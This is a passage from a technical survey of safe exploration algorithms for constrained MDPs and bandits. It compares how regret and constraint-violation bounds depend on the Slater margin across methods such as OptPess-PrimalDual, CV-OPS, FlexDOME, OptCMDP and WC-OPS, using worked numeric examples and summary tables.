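However, the margin must be positive. In the hard problem behind the 1/(dρ) lower bound, a safe learner can give the two unfamiliar actions a combined probability of at most 2d/(ρ + 2d). When d = 0, this limit is zero, so the learner can't try either action, however large ρ is. A user whose baseline has zero margin needs a different baseline, such as a do-nothing policy, even if it earns less.

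If ρ itself is small, there is no safer baseline to find. The lower bound of √K/ρ becomes proportional to K once ρ is about 1/√K. In the two-action problem behind that bound, with K = 10,000 and ρ = 0.01, the learner cannot tell whether the rewarding action uses exactly the budget or exceeds it by 0.0035. To be safe either way, it has to run the safe action about 26% of the time, which loses about 1,300 in reward if the rewarding action was within budget. A learner that always ran the rewarding action would exceed the budget by at most 35 in total.

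At ρ = 0, every allowed policy has a cost of exactly τ. With finite data, the learner must always allow for some error, so it can never certify any of them as safe.

### A safe final policy also requires some margin

Giving up safety during learning does not remove the problem if the final policy still has to meet the budget exactly. Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, prove this for offline learning, in which the learner receives N recorded transitions and can't collect more. Their result uses a coefficient C, which measures how much more often the best policy visits a state and action than the data do. For every algorithm, there is a problem with a single constraint in which the returned policy's expected excess cost is at least of order

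√(SCH³/N).

Here H is the effective horizon of a discounted problem. The excess shrinks with more samples but never reaches zero. With S = 5, C = 2 and H = 10, the formula gives an excess of 0.1 for a million samples and 0.01 for 100 million.

Without a margin, a learner may have no policy that it can guarantee is safe. In a problem with two actions, one has a cost of exactly τ, the budget, and the other has a cost of τ + e, but the learner doesn't know which is which. A policy that takes the first action with probability p exceeds the budget by (1 − p)e in one case and by pe in the other. These add up to e, so the larger is at least e/2. If e is about 1/√N, the data cannot reliably tell the actions apart, and no choice of p is safe in both cases. A third action with a cost of τ − ρ would solve this. With e = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the learner could split 95% of the probability equally between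 the first two actions, give the third action 5%, and stay within the budget in both cases.

When a strictly safe policy exists and the data cover it well enough, Chen and colleagues reach zero violation by lowering the budget slightly. The number of samples they need grows as (H/ρ)². A user whose margin ρ is near zero can settle for relaxed feasibility, which requires a number of samples that does not depend on ρ.

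### Bounded violation: a constant that can be enormous

Without a known safe policy, the learner will exceed the budget at first. The aim can then be to keep the total violation below some constant, however long the run.

Liu and colleagues, who built OptPess-LP, designed OptPess-PrimalDual for this case. The user supplies a cost c0 below τ that some policy is known to achieve, but not the policy. For this algorithm, the margin d = τ − c0 is therefore known to be achievable and can be as large as ρ.

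In episode k, the algorithm aims for a budget of τ − εₖ, where εₖ shrinks roughly as 1/√k. It penalizes cost and adjusts the penalty after each episode, like the primal-dual method of Vaswani and colleagues, but it uses optimistic estimates of both reward and cost.

Because the cost estimates are optimistic, early policies may exceed the budget. The errors and the reductions εₖ both add up to order √K, and the reductions eventually cancel the errors. This cancellation works only for the signed sum of violations, in which later episodes that are under budget offset earlier overruns.

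The proof also requires εₖ ≤ d/2, so that some policy fits the lowered budget with room to spare. Reaching that point takes on the order of H⁴S³A/d² episodes, each of which may exceed the budget by up to H − τ. With 5 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and d = 0.1, the formula gives 250 million episodes and a total violation of up to 2 billion. With the published εₖ, it takes at least 100 times as many episodes. The regret bound is of order √K/d + 1/d², as for OptPess-LP.

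OptPess-PrimalDual builds on a bandit algorithm whose theorem states all its constants. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints*, let the learner see the costs of all actions before it chooses one. Costs lie between −1 and 1, and the budget is zero. For a single constraint, their formulas give:

| Slater margin ρ | Constant term in regret | Limit on signed violation | Rounds until the limit is zero |
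| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 480 | 497 | 247,000 |
| 0.1 | 60,000 | 5,140 | 26 million |
| 0.01 | 60 million | 278,000 | 78 billion |

For small ρ, the violation limit grows as 1/ρ², and the number of rounds needed to offset the violation grows as 1/ρ⁴. The lowered budget can be met with slack only after 24/ρ² rounds, and by then the learner may have accumulated a violation of similar size. In the proof, the learner offsets about √t of the violation by round t, so offsetting a violation of order 1/ρ² takes about 1/ρ⁴ rounds, up to a constant factor.

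Results in practice can be far better than these limits. Liu, Shi and colleagues also used hospital data to simulate assigning patients to wards under constraints on capacity, fairness and nursing resources. In the run they show, the cumulative violations reached zero after 32 to 54 rounds. They chose the algorithm's parameters by hand, so the theorem does not directly cover this run.

### CV-OPS: finding a safe policy from nothing

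CV-OPS, by Stradi and colleagues, does not need to be given a baseline policy or an achievable cost. It assumes only that ρ is positive. It bounds positive violation, so episodes with costs below the limit do not offset violations in other episodes.

CV-OPS begins with an estimation phase that ignores reward. One algorithm chooses policies to minimise a weighted sum of the costs, while another puts more weight on whichever constraint does worst. The phase ends when the total observed cost is so far below the budget that neither noise nor the two algorithms' regret could explain the gap. CV-OPS then takes an equal mixture of all the policies it has run and computes a margin that this mixture is certain to have if the confidence widths hold. This margin is at least ρ/2. S-OPS uses the mixture as its baseline for the rest of the run.

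Violations can occur only during the estimation phase. Stradi and colleagues bound its length by (B/ρ)⁴ episodes, where B depends on the size of the problem and on δ. Each episode exceeds the budget by at most H, so positive violation is at most of order H/ρ⁴. This bound does not grow with K, but it increases 10,000-fold when ρ falls by a factor of ten.

The fourth power comes from a loose step in the proof. The stopping rule is certain to be met once ρt exceeds roughly B√(t ln t). The proof replaces ln t with the larger √t, which gives t = (B/ρ)⁴. Solving the condition directly gives about (B/ρ)² times a logarithm. With B = 10 and ρ = 0.1, this is about 117,000 episodes instead of 100 million. Stradi and colleagues mention that a bound of order 1/ρ² would follow if the policy-choosing algorithm had no logarithm in its regret.

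Even the smaller count is too large when ρ is close to zero. The stopping rule may then never apply, in which case the learner spends all K episodes minimising cost. Its regret is then proportional to K unless the lowest-cost policies also have high reward.

### Safety margins that decay over time

OptPess-PrimalDual lets episodes below the constraint limit offset episodes above it, and CV-OPS ends up running a mixture of policies. In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, Zuo, Wang and He (2026) wanted a method that adjusts a single policy until it is both safe and nearly optimal.

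The FlexDOME algorithm also lowers the budget by an amount εₖ, and it subtracts cost from reward using an adjustable weight. In each episode, it takes a small step towards increasing this weighted difference, rather than solving for the best policy, and then adjusts the weight. Methods that weight cost this way tend to swing back and forth between low-cost and high-cost policies. FlexDOME dampens these swings with a bonus for randomised policies and a penalty on large weights. The bonus and the penalty both shrink as k^(−1/6), and εₖ shrinks at the same rate up to a logarithmic factor.

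Let Eₖ be the remaining error from sampling and from incomplete optimisation. After an early phase, Zuo and colleagues show that the policy in episode k exceeds the budget by at most

max{0, Eₖ + (4H/ρ)k^(−1/6) − εₖ}.

Eₖ also shrinks about as fast as k^(−1/6), so a large enough εₖ eventually cancels both errors in every episode. Positive violation then stops accumulating, so its total is constant up to logarithmic factors.

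Reducing the budget also lowers reward by about Hεₖ/ρ per episode. Because εₖ shrinks so slowly, regret is of order K^(5/6). CV-OPS also keeps positive violation constant, and its regret bound grows only as √K. For a million episodes, K^(5/6) is 100,000 and √K is 1,000. FlexDOME's main advantage is therefore that it gives the user one policy instead of a mixture.

FlexDOME assumes that a strictly safe policy exists. The user doesn't need to know that policy, but does need a positive lower bound on ρ, which sets the highest price the algorithm can use. The early phase lasts until εₖ is at most ρ/2. The published formula for its length does not show ρ explicitly, but the proof also requires εₖ to be at least (4H/ρ)k^(−1/6). Together, these conditions give

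k ≥ (8H/ρ²)⁶.

For H = 10, this is about 2 billion episodes at ρ = 1.5 and about 3 × 10²³ at ρ = 0.1. "Near-constant" therefore describes only how the violation depends on K.

Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps. It kept violations close to zero, while two earlier Lagrangian methods oscillated and kept accumulating violations. With a fixed budget, FlexDOME had slightly higher regret than the better of the two. The tests used only a hundred-thousandth of the theoretical εₖ, because the full value would have been too cautious, so they support the design more than the theorem.

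### Square-root violation without any margin

The zero-violation algorithms lose reward because the set of policies they can certify as safe may not include the best one. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, avoid this by being optimistic about cost as well as reward. Their algorithm, OptCMDP, subtracts the confidence widths from the estimated costs and allows any transition model consistent with the data. A linear program then finds the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose optimistic cost is within the budget.

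When the widths hold, the best policy's optimistic cost is at most its true cost, so it is always a candidate, and the chosen policy's optimistic reward is at least R(π*). The chosen policy may exceed the budget, but only by as much as its optimistic cost understates its true cost. Running the policy shrinks that error, and over K episodes the errors add up to order √K. The proof never mixes the best policy with a safer one, which is the step that brings d or ρ into the other proofs.

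Efroni and colleagues bound both regret and positive violation by order H²√(S³AK), plus a term that doesn't grow with K. They assume only that some policy meets the budget. With 5 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, the regret bound breaks even after about 28,000 episodes, whatever the margins are. The same calculation for DOPE+ gives 290 million episodes at d = 0.1 and 1.3 million at d = 1.5. The difference is a rough measure of how many more episodes zero violation requires.

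At d = 0.1, OptPess-PrimalDual's violation limit of 2 billion is lower than the OptCMDP limit only after about 1.6 trillion episodes. At d = 1.5, its limit becomes the lower one after about 32 million episodes. This comparison favours OptPess-PrimalDual because its limit applies only to the signed sum, in which safe episodes can offset violations.

The variant OptCMDP-bonus reduces the linear program from 500 variables to 100 in this example, but it has a much larger constant term, and its regret bound breaks even only after about 26 million episodes. Efroni and colleagues also analyse two price-based methods that need less computation, but these require a strictly safe policy to exist and have bounds only for signed sums. The paper's ρ is the reward that a strictly safe policy loses relative to the best policy, divided by the safe policy's margin, rather than the Slater margin itself.

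SV-OPS, by Stradi and colleagues, extends the optimistic approach to rewards that change arbitrarily. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026) allows the costs to change as well. An earlier algorithm for this setting had regret and signed violation of order √K/ρ² with a margin and K^(3/4) without one. The new algorithm, WC-OPS, achieves order √K for both regret and positive violation without a margin when costs follow a fixed distribution.

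WC-OPS searches a set that, with high probability, contains every policy that meets the budget. It estimates each cost by a plain average as long as the total overrun stays below a threshold of order √k. A larger overrun is a sign that the costs are changing, so WC-OPS then gives recent observations more weight.

If the costs do change arbitrarily, the margin matters again. WC-OPS guarantees only a fraction r/(1 + r) of the best reward available without constraints, apart from a loss of order √K. Here r is a stricter margin, which some policy has to keep in every episode, at every state and action it can reach. The fraction is 9% when r = 0.1 and zero when r = 0.

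The WC-OPS bound on total positive violation does not depend on the margin, but it is loose. The theorem gives explicit constants, and with δ = 0.05 in the running example, the bound falls below the largest possible total only after about 140 million episodes. In synthetic tests, WC-OPS had about the same regret as OptCMDP and much less violation.

### Replacing the margin in price-based methods

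Optimistic methods solve a constrained problem in every episode, which takes a lot of computation when there are many states. Methods based on Lagrange multipliers need less computation, but their proofs usually rely on a margin to keep the multiplier from growing too large. Yu, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, remove that requirement in a simpler problem with no states or transitions to learn. In each round, the learner picks a point from a convex set and then sees the whole loss function and the whole constraint function.

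Standard methods keep a running total Q, which grows when the learner violates the constraint and sets the penalty for further violations. If some point satisfies the constraint with margin ρ, choosing it reduces Q by about ρ per round, so a high penalty eventually brings Q down. Without a margin, nothing is certain to reduce Q.

Yu, Lee and Lee therefore reduce the debt directly. If gₜ is the violation in round t, the update is

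Qₜ₊₁ = Qₜ + gₜ − Rₜ,

where Rₜ is a correction that depends on past prices. They choose it to cancel a term in the regret analysis that would otherwise grow with the price. Adding up the updates from Q₁ = 0 shows that total violation after T rounds equals the final debt plus all the corrections. In expectation, regret is of order √T and violation of order √T log T, with no margin in either bound.

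When the constraints are random, this result bounds only the signed sum of violations. It bounds positive violation in a different setting, where the learner's benchmark must satisfy the constraint in every round. It also does not cover CMDPs, where the learner sees costs only for the states it visits.

### Raising the budget

A simpler way to create a margin is to give a zero-violation algorithm a budget of τ + η. Both margins grow by η, so the learner can start exploring sooner. The learner's expected cost never exceeds τ + η, but it may exceed τ by up to η in every episode, for a total violation of up to ηK over K episodes.

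We can test this by adding a third policy, with a reward of 1.1 and a cost of τ + 0.1, to the two-policy example. With d = 0.01, η = 0.1 and K = 10,000, the total violation can reach 1,000. From episode 100 on, the learner can certify mixtures of the best allowed policy and the new one. Because it still overestimates costs by 1/√k, the mixture in episode k exceeds the original budget by 0.1 − 1/√k. These violations add up to about 810 over the run.

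An optimistic learner with the original budget instead underestimates costs by 1/√k. Its policy exceeds the budget by 1/√k or 0.1, whichever is smaller, and these excesses add up to about 190 over all episodes. The next table compares the approaches. Lost reward counts only episodes that earn less than the best allowed policy.

| Learner | Reward lost, K = 10,000 | Positive violation, K = 10,000 | Positive violation, K = 1,000,000 |
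| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero violation, budget τ | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero violation, budget τ + 0.1 | 70 | 810 | 98,000 |
| Optimistic, budget τ | 0 | 190 | 2,000 |

A smaller η reduces the violation but raises the regret again. When d is close to zero, the regret bound is roughly √K/η and the violation limit is ηK. Both equal K^(3/4) when η = K^(−1/4). For K = 10,000 episodes, η is then 0.1 and both are 1,000. For a million episodes, both are about 32,000, while the optimistic methods have √K = 1,000 for both regret and violation.

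Optimistic methods also raise the budget, but by an amount that depends on the policy and shrinks to zero as data accumulate. They require a policy's estimated cost minus its width to be at most τ, which is the same as requiring its estimated cost plus its width to be at most τ plus twice the width.

A fixed η is still the better choice when no single episode may go far over the budget. Optimistic methods limit the total violation but not its size in any one episode. In the running example, OptCMDP could begin with a policy whose cost is 10 when the budget is 2.0. With η = 0.1, a zero-violation algorithm could start from a baseline whose cost is slightly above 2.0, and it would never exceed 2.1 as long as its confidence widths hold.

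### Choosing a guarantee

In the table below, a margin is large if it is well above w/√K, the confidence width expected at the end of the run, and small if it is near or below that width. The bounds leave out constants, logarithms and the size of the problem, and assume margins below 1. The first row also leaves out the additive terms compared earlier. For S-OPS, the table uses Zuo and Stradi's improved bound, which grows as 1/d instead of 1/d². The CV-OPS bound predates that improvement, so it still contains 1/ρ².

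| What the user has | Violation the user can tolerate | Method | Regret | Violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline with large d | None | S-OPS or DOPE+ | √K/d | Zero |
| Baseline with small positive d, large ρ | None | MA-OPS | √K/ρ + 1/(dρ) | Zero |
| Baseline with d = 0, or small ρ | None | Run the baseline | Proportional to K | Zero |
| No baseline, but a cost known to be achievable, with large d | A fixed total, with credit for cheap episodes | OptPess-PrimalDual | √K/d + 1/d² | Signed sum of order 1/d² |
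| No baseline, large but unknown ρ | A fixed total | CV-OPS | √K/ρ² + 1/ρ⁴ | Positive violation of order 1/ρ⁴ |
| No baseline, a known lower bound on a large ρ, and a need for one final policy | A nearly fixed total | FlexDOME | K^(5/6) | Positive violation nearly constant in K |
| Any margins, including zero | A total that grows as √K | OptCMDP, SV-OPS or WC-OPS | √K | Positive violation of order √K |
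| Baseline with a cost below τ + η | Up to η in every episode | S-OPS with a budget of τ + η | √K/(d + η) | Positive violation of up to ηK |
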